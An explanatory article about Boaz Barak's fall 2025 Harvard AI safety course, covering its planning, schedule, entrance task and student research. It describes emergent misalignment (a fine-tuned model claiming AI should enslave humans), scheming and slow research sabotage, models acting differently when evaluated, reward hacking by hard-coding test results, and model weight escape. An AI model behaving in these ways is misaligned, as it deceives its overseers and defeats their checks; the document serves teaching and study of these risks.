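# Boaz Barak's AI Safety Course at Harvard (CS 2881r, Fall 2025)

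## How the course was planned and its students chosen

CS 2881R, officially titled "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", was a graduate course that Boaz Barak taught at Harvard University in fall 2025. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, and safety is the broader work of keeping such systems from doing harm. The class met on Thursday afternoons from 4 September. Four teaching fellows (Harvard's name for teaching assistants) helped run it. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, describes the work in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, written for people at other universities who want to start something similar. The course ran again in fall 2026, and lecture notes from that run are in the blog category *ML Theory seminar*.

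### Barak before the course

Barak came to AI safety from theoretical computer science. His home page lists work on computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory different problems demand), algorithms, cryptography and quantum computing, and a graduate textbook on complexity that he wrote with Sanjeev Arora. In recent years he moved towards machine learning, and in the springs of 2021 and 2023 he taught a Harvard seminar on the foundations of deep learning. The 2023 seminar included a single three-hour lecture on safety. Barak's write-up, *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), covers topics from self-driving car crashes and unfair bail decisions to the possibility that AI systems will one day act as adversaries. From fall 2025 he divided his time between a Harvard chair and OpenAI, where he works on the alignment team, according to his forum profile. The course website disclosed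 his OpenAI work as a potential conflict of interest.

Barak set out his views on AI safety in two essays from the first half of 2025, before he had a syllabus. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January, he argued that alignment should mean "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. An AI should follow a detailed written specification to the letter where it is clear and follow its spirit, as an ordinary person would read it, where it is not, even when an adversary supplies part of the input. He ranked detecting misuse above refusing harmful requests, and doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is on the critical path to safety. He compared AI with aviation, where about one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident, but the fatality rate took fifty years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He does not think AI has fifty years.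 He also expected future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so that lessons from today's models should carry over. The course relies heavily on that premise because it is built on student experiments with small models. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, from June, he assumed that the technical problem can be solved and asked what could still go wrong. He listed a literal arms race, a surveillance state, social upheaval and too little investment in safety. Better training methods would not fix these problems, which are reasons for a syllabus that covers more than machine learning.

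### The call for suggestions

On 3 July 2025, two months before the first class, Barak posted a *Call for suggestions* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He had a list of wishes, which he admitted were "somewhat conflicting", but no plan yet. He wanted to cover the ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction, misuse and bias to arms races and loss of control, and what the field could learn from software security, aviation and car safety, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He also wanted to include policy, both companies' internal frameworks and government regulation, as well as forecasts of the future and the methods behind them.

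All this had to fit into a small part of the term, because Barak intended 80% of the course to be technical. He wrote that he gets "antsy" without his "dosage of math and code". The technical part would cover research papers and results on evaluations, attacks, mitigations, interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers build to show a particular fault so they can study it. By late September, he was wondering in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* whether he had the balance right.

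Barak also decided not to use anyone else's curriculum. He called this a quirk, saying he had never managed to teach from other people's material and had often ended up writing a textbook instead. He also wanted an excuse to work through recent results himself. Planning a course this way takes a lot of work, and most people who want to run one don't need to copy it. Commenters pointed him to existing courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford, and Elad Hazan, who had taught the earlier of two Princeton versions, offered his slides. One commenter praised the "paper debate" in the later Princeton version for drawing students into the material.

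The suggestions about content varied. A commenter from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, acknowledged a bias and asked for a fairly large share of the course to cover scheming, in which a model feigns good behaviour to gain power later. The proposed reading distinguished preventing a single catastrophic act by such a model from catching diffuse harm, such as slow sabotage of research, where no one action on its own reveals the scheming. Barak replied that he wanted to discuss the more general problem that a model may be able to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart and behave differently in each.

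Another commenter wanted class time spent on takeoff speeds, or how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A third warned Barak that many students would conclude that their life plans had just changed, and said he should have advice ready for them.

The most interesting requests drew on Barak's own field, complexity theory. Complexity theorists have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. These results are called barriers, and one commenter proposed teaching similar barriers for alignment. For example, if people get only one attempt at making a fully superhuman AI safe, any method that depends on first watching such a system behave is useless, and students can discard it without examining the details. The commenter conceded that barriers in alignment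 would be nowhere near as crisp as those in mathematics. This is a serious weakness, because a barrier theorem saves work only because it has been proved, and the premise about a single attempt is disputed.

Another commenter asked for at least an overview of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. They suggested covering Vingean reflection, the question of how an agent can have grounds to trust a more capable one whose actions it cannot predict. Barak answered that such questions are close to his background. Complexity theory has many results on how a weak verifier can check the work of a powerful prover. But he still planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter objected that no rigorous empirical science exists without some theory, and that Barak had surely not taught cryptography, which also involves adversaries, purely by experiment.

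The objection has some merit. In his 2023 write-up, Barak had treated "verification is easier than creation" as a principle that might help weak humans check strong machines, so he was leaving out material he knew unusually well. But he had also acknowledged in the same write-up that nobody yet had verification schemes for machine learning that could reliably reduce the error rate to zero, and an empirical course at least gives students something they can run. The eventual schedule included a week each on scheming and recursive self-improvement but none on agent foundations.

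### Measurement and scale

By 21 July Barak had planned enough of the course to advertise it. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* is addressed to students at Harvard and at MIT, whose students can cross-register. It opens with a chart of various people's predictions for the next decade, plotted by economic output and life expectancy. Barak got the numbers from OpenAI's model o3 and labelled them as illustrative. The predictions range from a utopia in which output rises by 55% over the decade to a catastrophe in which it falls by 30% and life expectancy drops by thirty years. He wrote that the course would focus on the technical side of avoiding the chart's bottom left corner, where output and life expectancy are lowest.

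Measurement was one of two things he promised to focus on in particular. Barak observes that in AI, the converse of the saying "you cannot improve what you do not measure" also tends to hold: once researchers can measure an objective, they usually find a way to improve on it. Safety is hard to measure because what matters may be a system's worst behaviour rather than its average, the way several systems and people interact, or something like "cheating" that is hard to define. If Barak is right about the converse, a good test for deception would be very valuable, and much of the work lies in building one.

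The other focus was scale. AI systems keep using more data and computing power and becoming more capable, and people keep deploying them more widely, so a snapshot of today's problems can mislead. Barak therefore wanted students to ask whether each risk and each remedy gets better or worse with scale. In the 2023 write-up, he had noted that greater capability reduces some risks but increases the harm a malicious user can do, though it may also help defenders.

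Barak then listed nineteen possible questions for the term, including how to define "scheming" precisely, whether bad behaviour can always be traced to a model's data or objectives, and how AI might affect warfare. He warned that the class would probably not get to many of them.

### Getting a seat

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the course website, listed formal prerequisites like those of a theory course: mathematical maturity, proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, and machine learning at the level of an undergraduate course. Applicants also had to be comfortable programming in Python and able to train a basic neural network. In Harvard's Q report (2025), the official end-of-term evaluation, fifteen students who had finished the course described the background they thought necessary. Most named programming, machine learning or research experience. Only one asked for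 mathematical ability, and another complained that the course "doesn't use any real math". The sample is small, but it suggests that someone planning a similar course could relax the theory requirements well before the practical ones.

To apply, students first filled in an interest form, which drew 274 responses. Those from Harvard and MIT were then invited to a code repository containing "homework zero", a replication task that they had to submit to be considered. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. on Monday 4 August 2025, two weeks after the introductory post, and Barak offered to reimburse up to $40 of computing costs. He said he capped the class because a larger one would make good discussion harder and because computing power for the students' experiments was limited. The staff then chose students based on a combination of homework score, interest and background. Rinberg does not give the weights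 or the number of people who submitted the homework. About a quarter of the 274 got a seat, but this is not an acceptance rate, because some may never have attempted the task.

Barak had used this kind of filter before. In *CS 229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ahdritz, Barak and Kaplun set a homework zero for the deep learning seminar, explaining that limited teaching resources forced them to cap enrollment. It was a problem set, and they asked applicants not to search for the exact question and copy the answer. For the safety course, Barak instead asked applicants to reproduce a recent research finding.

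The finding was emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models, training them further on a small, chosen set of completions containing insecure code, and found that the models went wrong on subjects unrelated to programming. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first lecture, give the example of a model that comes to hold that AI should enslave humans. Companies and researchers often fine-tune models to improve them at a narrow job, and the effects would be expected to stay mostly within that job. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in reviewing the work, the fine-tuned model can still refuse a directly harmful request while its answers to open-ended questions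 about power or society get worse.

Applicants worked from a follow-up by Turner and colleagues, who made the effect much easier to study. They replaced the code with narrow sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and got emergent misalignment in three families of models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), the smallest model having only half a billion parameters. They also produced the effect while training far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every entry of a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. A method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and learns a correction BA, called an adapter, where B is d × r and A is r × k, so that the model computes with W + BA. The number r is the rank. Turner and colleagues needed only a single adapter of rank 1, in which B is one column and A is one row. For a 1,000 by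 1,000 matrix, that means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

To reproduce such a result, a student has to fine-tune a small model on one of the bad datasets, ask it open-ended questions, and compare its answers with those of the original. A second model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. The coherence score helps distinguish bad values from nonsense caused by fine-tuning damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, and found that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. An applicant who tried only a few questions could therefore easily over- or underestimate the effect.

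This was a good entrance test. It called for the skills that students later said they had needed, fit a $40 budget, and had applicants measure something before the first lecture on measurement. It also fit Rinberg's rule that assignments should be hard to do and easy to verify. Its main weakness is AI assistance. The course let students use generative AI freely and raised its expectations to match, and Rinberg suspects that better tools may make replications too easy to serve as assignments. Barak also made homework zero public on the course website in September. Anyone who reuses it now should probably ask for a variation on the published result, and perhaps for a short conversation about it.

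The Q report gives a class size of 65, and Rinberg's account gives 69. Rinberg estimates that about half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of whom were working towards doctorates. Barak mentions scientists, engineers and law students. Many were already interested in the subject. Jay Chooi helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group and wanted to find threats he had overlooked. Atticus Wang, a mathematics student from MIT, had started paying attention when AI systems began solving competition problems. Not everybody enrolled purely out of interest. In the Q report, where students could give more than one reason for enrolling, 22 ticked "elective" and 14 ticked a requirement of their department or concentration (Harvard's word for a major).

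## What was taught and how a weekly class ran

The class met on 13 Thursdays between 4 September and 4 December 2025. The dates, subjects and guests below are from the schedule on Harvard's course website.

| Week | Date | Subject | Guest lecturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Sept | Introduction | – |
| 2 | 11 Sept | Modern training of language models | – |
| 3 | 18 Sept | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
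| 4 | 25 Sept | Model specifications and compliance | – |
| 5 | 2 Oct | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| 6 | 9 Oct | Recursive self-improvement | – |
| 7 | 16 Oct | Capabilities vs. safety | – |
| 8 | 23 Oct | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| 9 | 30 Oct | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| 10 | 6 Nov | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
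| 11 | 13 Nov | Emotional reliance and persuasion | – |
| 12 | 20 Nov | Military and surveillance applications | – |
| 13 | 4 Dec | AI 2035: possible futures, with student projects | – |

Barak revised the plan as he went, and the schedule doesn't quite match what happened. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he wrote that he would move the material on catastrophic risks and responsible scaling to 16 October. (Responsible scaling policies are companies' commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable.) The schedule lists only "Capabilities vs. Safety" for that day. It also lists regulation, standards and audits as sub-topics of "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion". These appear to be left over from a policy class that Barak replaced.

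Some guests are missing from the schedule too. In late September Barak named Joel Becker of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, as a confirmed speaker. The schedule has no date for him, though 16 October would fit his subject best. In Harvard's Q report, one student lists METR among the organisations that sent speakers, and another praises "the economists' presentations", although Chatterji is the only economist on the schedule. The end of term is also unclear. The schedule puts student presentations on 4 December, but Rinberg writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that students brought their posters to class on 10 December.

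Barak had intended 80% of the course to be technical. Judging by the titles, four classes were mainly technical (training, attacks and security, scheming, and interpretability), and three mixed technical questions with policy or forecasting (model specifications, recursive self-improvement, and capabilities versus safety). The class on content policies was about policy, and those on economics, emotional reliance, and military and surveillance uses were about society. Even counting the mixed classes as technical, little more than half the classes were. The projects and experiments were also technical, so technical work probably made up a larger share of what students did overall. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* listed nineteen questions. Of their topics, the schedule included warfare and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but not unlearning, which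 means making a model forget something.

Of the ten guests on the schedule, four worked at OpenAI and three at Anthropic, and none is listed under a university or a government. Barak wrote that he had a higher "hit rate" with OpenAI speakers and knew better which of them would suit a topic. He also didn't want a series of visitors giving "canned talks", so he taught many classes himself and tried to build each one on what students had already seen. The schedule lists guests in only five of the thirteen classes. Rinberg says that most lectures relied heavily on guests, but about half seems closer, even with a few unlisted speakers. According to Windows on Theory (2026), Barak's blog, Carlini returned in fall 2026, and two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, led the economics class.

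### A Thursday class

Class ran from 3:45 to 6:30 p.m. Students did the reading beforehand on Perusall, an online platform where they could comment on and discuss the texts. Barak read the comments to see what had confused people and used them to shape later lectures. For week 2, the schedule marks five research papers as pre-reading and lists ten other items, and one student put the reading at more than 150 pages. The staff enforced the reading requirement only lightly.

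In class, Barak or a guest lectured, with discussion along the way and sometimes a vote or a group exercise. In most weeks, about four students then spent 15 minutes presenting a small experiment on the week's subject. A few students wrote up the class afterwards. Barak announced in *CS 2881* (2025) that future posts about the course would go to LessWrong. The videos went to YouTube, and Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) links to the playlist and to a recording of the final oral presentations. LessWrong's page on the course lists lecture notes for weeks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, but only write-ups of experiments after that.

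Attendance was mandatory. Students could use laptops if they sat at the back, where they wouldn't distract others. A fixed camera recorded the room automatically, so the videos can miss the whiteboard and parts of the discussion. Barak promised not to record outside speakers who objected. He encouraged students to use generative AI for both studying and assignments.

Guests who couldn't travel spoke over Zoom. Carlini and Warr were the first, in week 3, and all four interpretability speakers in week 10 were remote. The students still sat together in the classroom, and Barak brought the microphone to whoever wanted to speak.

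### Week 1: three readings that disagree

For the first class, Barak assigned three texts with very different views of AI's future. Chooi, Siwek and Wang recorded what their classmates thought of the texts.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that however fast AI improves, safety concerns and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems will slow its adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, since a model that scores in the top 10% on the bar exam may still make a poor lawyer. They expect political and economic incentives to keep people in control. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and adapt, over nonproliferation, which limits who can have the technology. They warn that nonproliferation can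 reduce competition and make the world more fragile.

The class debated whether AI is so hard to interpret, given that a model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A doctor could use that reasoning to check a diagnosis, but might also spend less time checking if the flawed steps were convincing. Students expected AI to start as an adviser in medicine and defence, and expected organisations to then be tempted to let it decide more because this would save time and money. "AI 2027", the third reading, raises the more basic objection that AI, unlike electricity, can speed up its own development.

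The second reading was METR's study of task length. METR timed people on tasks ranging from software work that took seconds to machine learning problems that took about eight hours. It then estimated how long a task, measured in human time, a model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, this was about 50 minutes. The task length that models could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Students doubted that such tasks capture how messy real software engineering is. They also questioned using time to measure difficulty, because some long tasks are tedious but need little expertise.

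In his lecture, Barak extended the trend by four years and projected systems that consistently finish software tasks that take people months. That goes further than the figures in the reading support. A task length of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches about 116 hours, or three working weeks, after four years, and only at a 50% success rate. The trend has held up well. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, it gives about seven hours for December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

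"AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems that improve their successors become superhuman within five years, while the United States and China race each other. Several students found the timeline too short, given how slowly people adopt new technology. Wang replied that the danger in the scenario comes mainly from competition and from systems that may be deployed only inside the laboratories, so it does not depend on public adoption. This is also a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the slow adoption they describe applies to hospitals and armies much more than to a company using its own models for research.

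Others asked why the predictions contained so much seemingly arbitrary detail. According to the notes, the scenario shows one path someone might reach by repeatedly asking what would plausibly happen next, and not necessarily the most likely one. That is fair, but a long series of plausible steps can still be very improbable as a whole. Another student asked why controls on chip exports weren't the top priority if an arms race drives so much of the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered that they are probably good, but that the United States would waste even a two-year lead. He thought China would probably steal the model weights, and the United States would speed up instead of using the time to pause or proceed cautiously.

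### Week 1: what AGI and alignment mean

Barak's lecture began with two ways people define artificial general intelligence (AGI), by what a system can do or by what it changes. His capability-based example was a system that can do 90% of the remote jobs that take a worker at the 90th percentile a week. In his impact-based example, AI has replaced at least half the remote jobs in the current economy. Years may pass between AI reaching a capability and having that kind of impact, as happened with electric cars. The first mass-produced one came out in 1996, and it took another twenty years for significant numbers of people to drive one.

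Students pointed out that jobs change as machines take over old ones, so the impact-based definition keeps shifting. They also suggested that people might recognise AGI only in hindsight, the way economists date recessions. In his lecture, Barak doubted that people and AI would compete on equal terms for long, because once AI can do a task at all, the cost of having it do so tends to fall very quickly.

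He then sorted attempts to define alignment into three kinds:

- **Principles** are abstract rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics or Kant's categorical imperative.
- **Character training** aims for a model that behaves as a moral, thoughtful person would. Anthropic's Claude is the best-known example.
- **Written specifications** describe in detail how a model should behave in many situations, much as laws do for people, and like laws they leave gaps to interpret.

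Principles and character give general guidance, principles and specifications depend on explicit reasoning, and character and specifications depend on data. Barak had argued for specifications in January, though the lecture was meant to avoid strong opinions on which risks matter most.

People also disagree about whether more capable models are harder to align. A strong model might scheme where a weak one couldn't, but strong models also follow instructions better and understand more of what people mean. According to the notes, the evidence so far favors the more optimistic view, though stronger models may fail more catastrophically.

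Barak listed failure modes roughly in order from the familiar to science fiction. He began with hacked or jailbroken systems, misuse such as deepfakes and bioweapons, and models that fail in situations unlike their training. Next was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the job, for instance by writing the expected test results into its code. Then came supervising work too long and complex for people to check, social harms such as job losses and emotional attachment, and surveillance, concentrated power and arms races. The last two were the theft or escape of a model's weights, and scheming. Most of these came up again later in the term, but no class was devoted to unfamiliar situations or to supervising work that people can't check.

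### Students write the rules

In *Modern LLM Training* (2025), Chen summarises the message of week 2 as being that the training methods that succeeded were those that could use more data and computing power. In week 4 the class turned to what developers should train a model to do. In *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety?* (2025), Hugh Van Deventer, a student, cites research by Ahmed and colleagues that found models do not always follow their specifications, with compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers.

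In week 4 Barak had groups of students write their own specifications. This took much longer than he had planned, so he had to skip some material and postpone Van Deventer's experiment to the following week. He thought some of the discussion might inform future changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave.

Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, gave the students more practice in week 5. He presented a real case in which a Facebook user had posted a picture of Joseph Goebbels with a quotation (Yang and Crosier Samuel, *Content Policies*, 2025). Moderators removed the post because Meta's rules forbid content that praises, substantially supports or represents Nazis. Users appealed, saying the post was meant to criticize false information. The class split almost evenly but leaned towards allowing the post, and Meta's independent Oversight Board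 also decided to allow it.

The students then voted on which images an AI system should be willing to generate, among them Taylor Swift hugging Kermit the Frog, a Renaissance-style beheading and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower. Afterwards, they had to write a policy consistent with their votes. A ban on violence would rule out many Renaissance paintings, while a ban on only realistic violence requires a definition of "realistic". The meaning of a picture can also depend on the request. A picture of Donald Trump in front of a flag is harmless if the user asked for it, but looks like a political endorsement if the user asked who the best president was. All the students' policies had loopholes. The exercise needs no computing power and little preparation, so other teachers could easily copy it.

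### Recursive self-improvement

Week 6 was about what happens when AI helps to build better AI. Barak let I(t) stand for the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at time t with a fixed success rate, cost and time limit, such as a 50% success rate, $100 and one hour. If I grows by the same amount each year, progress is linear. If it grows by the same factor each year, progress is exponential, as in METR's trend. In the worrying case, each improvement also shortens the wait for the next. Then I(t) = K/(t* − t), with K a constant, and I goes to infinity at the finite date t*. For example, if one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

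To see which case applies, Barak added computing power, C, which AI needs in order to improve and which better AI can help to produce:

dI/dt ∝ I^α · C^(1−α)  and  dC/dt ∝ I^c

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much progress depends on existing intelligence as opposed to computing power, and c sets how strongly intelligence speeds up the growth of computing power. When c is above 1, I becomes infinite in finite time, which is the "intelligence explosion". When c equals 1, growth is exponential. When c is below 1, growth is only polynomial, but it can still be dramatic. For example, with α and c both at one half, I eventually grows as the sixth power of time. The model's predictions depend heavily on c, whose value is unknown.

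Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, was a reason for caution. Services that are hard to automate become relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a farmer produces six meals a day, a teacher teaches four students, and both earn the same. A day's teaching then costs each student one and a half meals. If farmers start producing thirty meals a day and wages stay equal, that day costs each student seven and a half. Work that AI cannot do would likewise take up a larger share of the economy, unless self-improving AI eventually learned to do it.

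The class also returned to the dates in "AI 2027". In the scenario, AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman researcher follows that September. Even then, research goes only about fifty times faster, because computing power limits it. Models now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, but the scenario's 2027 milestones are still ahead.

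## What research the students did

Every graded assignment in CS 2881R was a piece of research. Students replicated a published result at midterm and finished the term with a paper and a poster.

### The assignments

The weekly experiments were optional, earned no credit and did not replace any other work. The staff left them very open-ended. Topics in the class's posts include tuning prompts with reinforcement learning, agents that cheat rather than fail, and the economic impact of AI models.

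For the midterm mini-project, students recreated a result from one of five papers the staff suggested and had to add a small variation, such as different prompts, another model or a new dataset. Barak reimbursed about $50 of computing costs per group. Students could also try out partners without committing to them for the final project.

The final project began in early November. About two weeks later, each group had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching fellow. Groups then had roughly two weeks, including Thanksgiving, to finish a paper of 5 to 10 pages in the style of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The paper was due on 3 December, and the poster followed a week later. The course website lists nineteen projects, most by groups of two to four. Barak offered about $500 per project for computing, and most groups spent much less.

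Most groups chose to have their compulsory meeting with Rinberg, who had to limit each one to 30 minutes. Rinberg thought the requirement worked well because students came prepared. The whole class could see the proposals, but few students seem to have looked at any besides their own. The main benefit of the proposals was that every group had to write something down.

Students could do either an extended replication, a larger version of the mini-project, or open-ended research, which was for those who hoped to continue the work after the course. The staff judged open-ended projects on their literature review, their evaluations and their "theory of change", an explanation of how the work would help make AI safer. Rinberg collected ideas from other researchers, and about five groups worked on one.

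Replication made the grading manageable. To recreate the chart of a paper's main result, a student has to get the data, the model and the evaluation right, but a grader only has to compare two charts. Students also had to add a variation, so they couldn't just run an AI coding tool on the original researchers' published code. Grading is harder when the charts don't match, because the student may have made a mistake or the original result may be fragile. Comparing charts also helps little with open-ended research, which has no earlier chart to match. There, a group can write a convincing theory of change for a result that turns out to be wrong.

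### Pepe's week 1 experiment

Valerio Pepe presented the first weekly experiment on 4 September. Applicants had shown in homework zero that training a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it worse in general. Pepe tested whether good examples from one narrow area can make it better in general, and wrote up the results in *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Pepe had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 50 questions on bioethics and then vary their details to produce first 600 questions and then 6,000. One question was whether to fund expensive fertility treatment when basic prenatal care lacks money, and a variation replaced these with heart surgery and preventive care. GPT-4o then answered every question under instructions to follow the four principles of bioethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Pepe fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which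 has about a billion parameters, on these answers, using a rank-16 adapter and going through the data eight times. The test consisted of 50 questions on environmental policy, and GPT-4o scored each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence.

Alignment rose from 77.6 to 82.4 and coherence from 81.8 to 84.9, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. An earlier attempt with only 600 examples had failed.

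The experiment gives some evidence that training on one subject changed the answers on another, but weaker evidence that the answers became more ethical. Pepe's example is a question about whether to enforce fishing quotas even if communities lose their livelihood. The original model listed pros and cons, put the sustainability of fish stocks on both lists, and never answered the question. The fine-tuned model's answer was shorter and took the position that any quotas should aim to protect livelihoods. GPT-4o scored the first answer 75 for alignment and the second 85. The second answer is clearer, but if a model can raise its alignment score by no longer contradicting itself, the score partly measures competence.

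The choice of judge is another weakness. According to the class notes, the judge was a second copy of the small Llama model, which struggled to answer these questions and so was unlikely to grade the answers well. Pepe says it was GPT-4o, and a first-hand account is more likely to be right. But GPT-4o had also written the training answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

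The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. Pepe got them by having the judge score each answer ten times, which measures how much its scores vary but adds no new questions. If the ten scores for an answer were nearly identical, the intervals should be about three times as wide (√10 ≈ 3.2), and the two alignment intervals would then overlap. Comparing the models question by question might still show a real difference. A stronger design would use human judges or a model from another company, and would add a control model trained on bioethics answers that GPT-4o wrote without the four principles. If the control improved just as much, the principles would not be the cause.

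Pepe then tried training data with no particular ethical content. It came from Tülu 3, a public collection of more than a million ordinary requests with answers, mostly from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pepe trained one copy of the small Llama model on 6,000 of these answers, which is called off-policy training because other models had written them. For on-policy training, Pepe had Llama answer the same 6,000 requests and trained a second copy on those answers. This time the test questions came from the original work on emergent misalignment.

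| Model | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on its own answers | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 79.9 | 75.4 |

These figures are from the class notes. Pepe later corrected some numbers on the lecture slides and described the gain in alignment as small, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size. The small rise in alignment after off-policy training was within the margin of error. Pepe also mixed the two kinds of data, changing the proportions in steps of 20%. Coherence rose roughly linearly with the share of Llama's own answers, and exceeded the original model's only when that share was above half.

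Many classmates were surprised, because models that train on their own output for too long tend to degrade, a problem researchers call model collapse. Pepe guessed that this training was too short for collapse, and that brief exposure to the style of a very different model mainly confuses a small one. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on GPT-4o's answers had raised coherence in the bioethics experiment. Perhaps the bioethics answers were uniform enough for a small model to imitate, while Tülu's mixture of homework, logic puzzles and essays was too varied.

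### The final projects

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists nineteen projects. Five studied how models acquire traits or represent concepts internally. Three of these used persona vectors or similar directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Three projects examined how far to trust chains of thought or how their length affects misbehaviour. Three dealt with falsehoods: invented case law, geometric signs that a model is likely to make something up, and a way to detect misinformation that needs few resources. Two tried to identify which model had written a text, one looked at conversations with delusional users, one at moral choices, and one at an alternative to reinforcement learning. The remaining three studied either attacks on models or models that hide their reasoning.

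One group could tell with 89% accuracy which of seven models had written a text. Another reached at least 90%, but it only had to distinguish GPT-4.1 from a small Llama model, where guessing would be right half the time. The group that tried evolution strategies used a method that tests random changes to a model and favours those that work. It avoided reward hacking on one task, but only within a narrow range of settings.

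Revised versions of at least two projects have since appeared as research papers. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) proposes low-compute measures for detecting when a model's chain of thought is no longer useful for monitoring it. Only Liu, of the eight authors, lists a Harvard affiliation, so this was not a typical student group. In the course version, the warning signs were clearest early in training. In the paper, they emerged at different rates for different faults, and the group recommends checking throughout training.

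### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

The other project with a later version also changed its conclusions, and more substantially. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, followed up a report from Anthropic that its models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. The students used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. To get a vector v for a concept such as betrayal, they averaged the model's activations on sentences about betrayal and subtracted the average for contrasting sentences. They scaled v to length 1 and added it back at one layer while the model was answering a question:

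h → h + αv

Here h is the layer's activation and α is the injection strength. They told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

In the best configuration, the model detected and named the concept 20% of the time, the same rate Anthropic had reported. Over all the configurations they tried, the rate was 3.3%. When they asked only whether an injection had happened, the model was right 60% of the time at best, and when they asked it to choose between two concepts, it was right 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both. When they injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

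The students were most surprised that the model could classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% from guessing. But accuracy over all configurations was 18%, below chance, partly because incoherent answers counted as failures. The 70% figure overstates the model's ability, because testing many layers and strengths on a handful of concepts will produce some high scores by luck.

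Hahami and colleagues later rewrote the paper as *Detecting the Disturbance*, with better controls. They asked the model questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether the Earth is flat, and found that the injection pushed it towards "yes" in general. This bias fully explained the model's apparent success at detecting whether an injection had happened. They then asked it which of ten sentences contained the injection, which the bias could not help it answer. The model did far better than chance, but only if the injection came in the first few of its 32 layers. In the original paper, the model had judged the injection's strength better when the injection came in later layers.

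The revised paper also offers a mechanism. In one test, every attention head in the layer just after the injection picked out the right sentence from five. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words.) The model then needed another ten to fifteen layers to turn this signal into an answer, while the disturbance was fading. A late injection leaves too few layers to do that. The students had reproduced a published number within a month, but working out what caused it took longer than the course allowed.

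### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is an effect in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a researcher tells a "teacher" model to love owls and has it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also tends to prefer owls. This matters for safety because developers often train models on other models' output, and reading the data would not reveal the trait.

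Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, looked for where subliminal learning happens. They first found that a prompt can produce a similar effect without any training. Telling a model to love a number associated with an animal raised the probability that it named that animal as its favourite from 1% to 93%. Writing the number in Roman, Chinese or Thai numerals reduced the probability to 75%, 71% and 34% respectively, so the effect depends partly on how the number is written.

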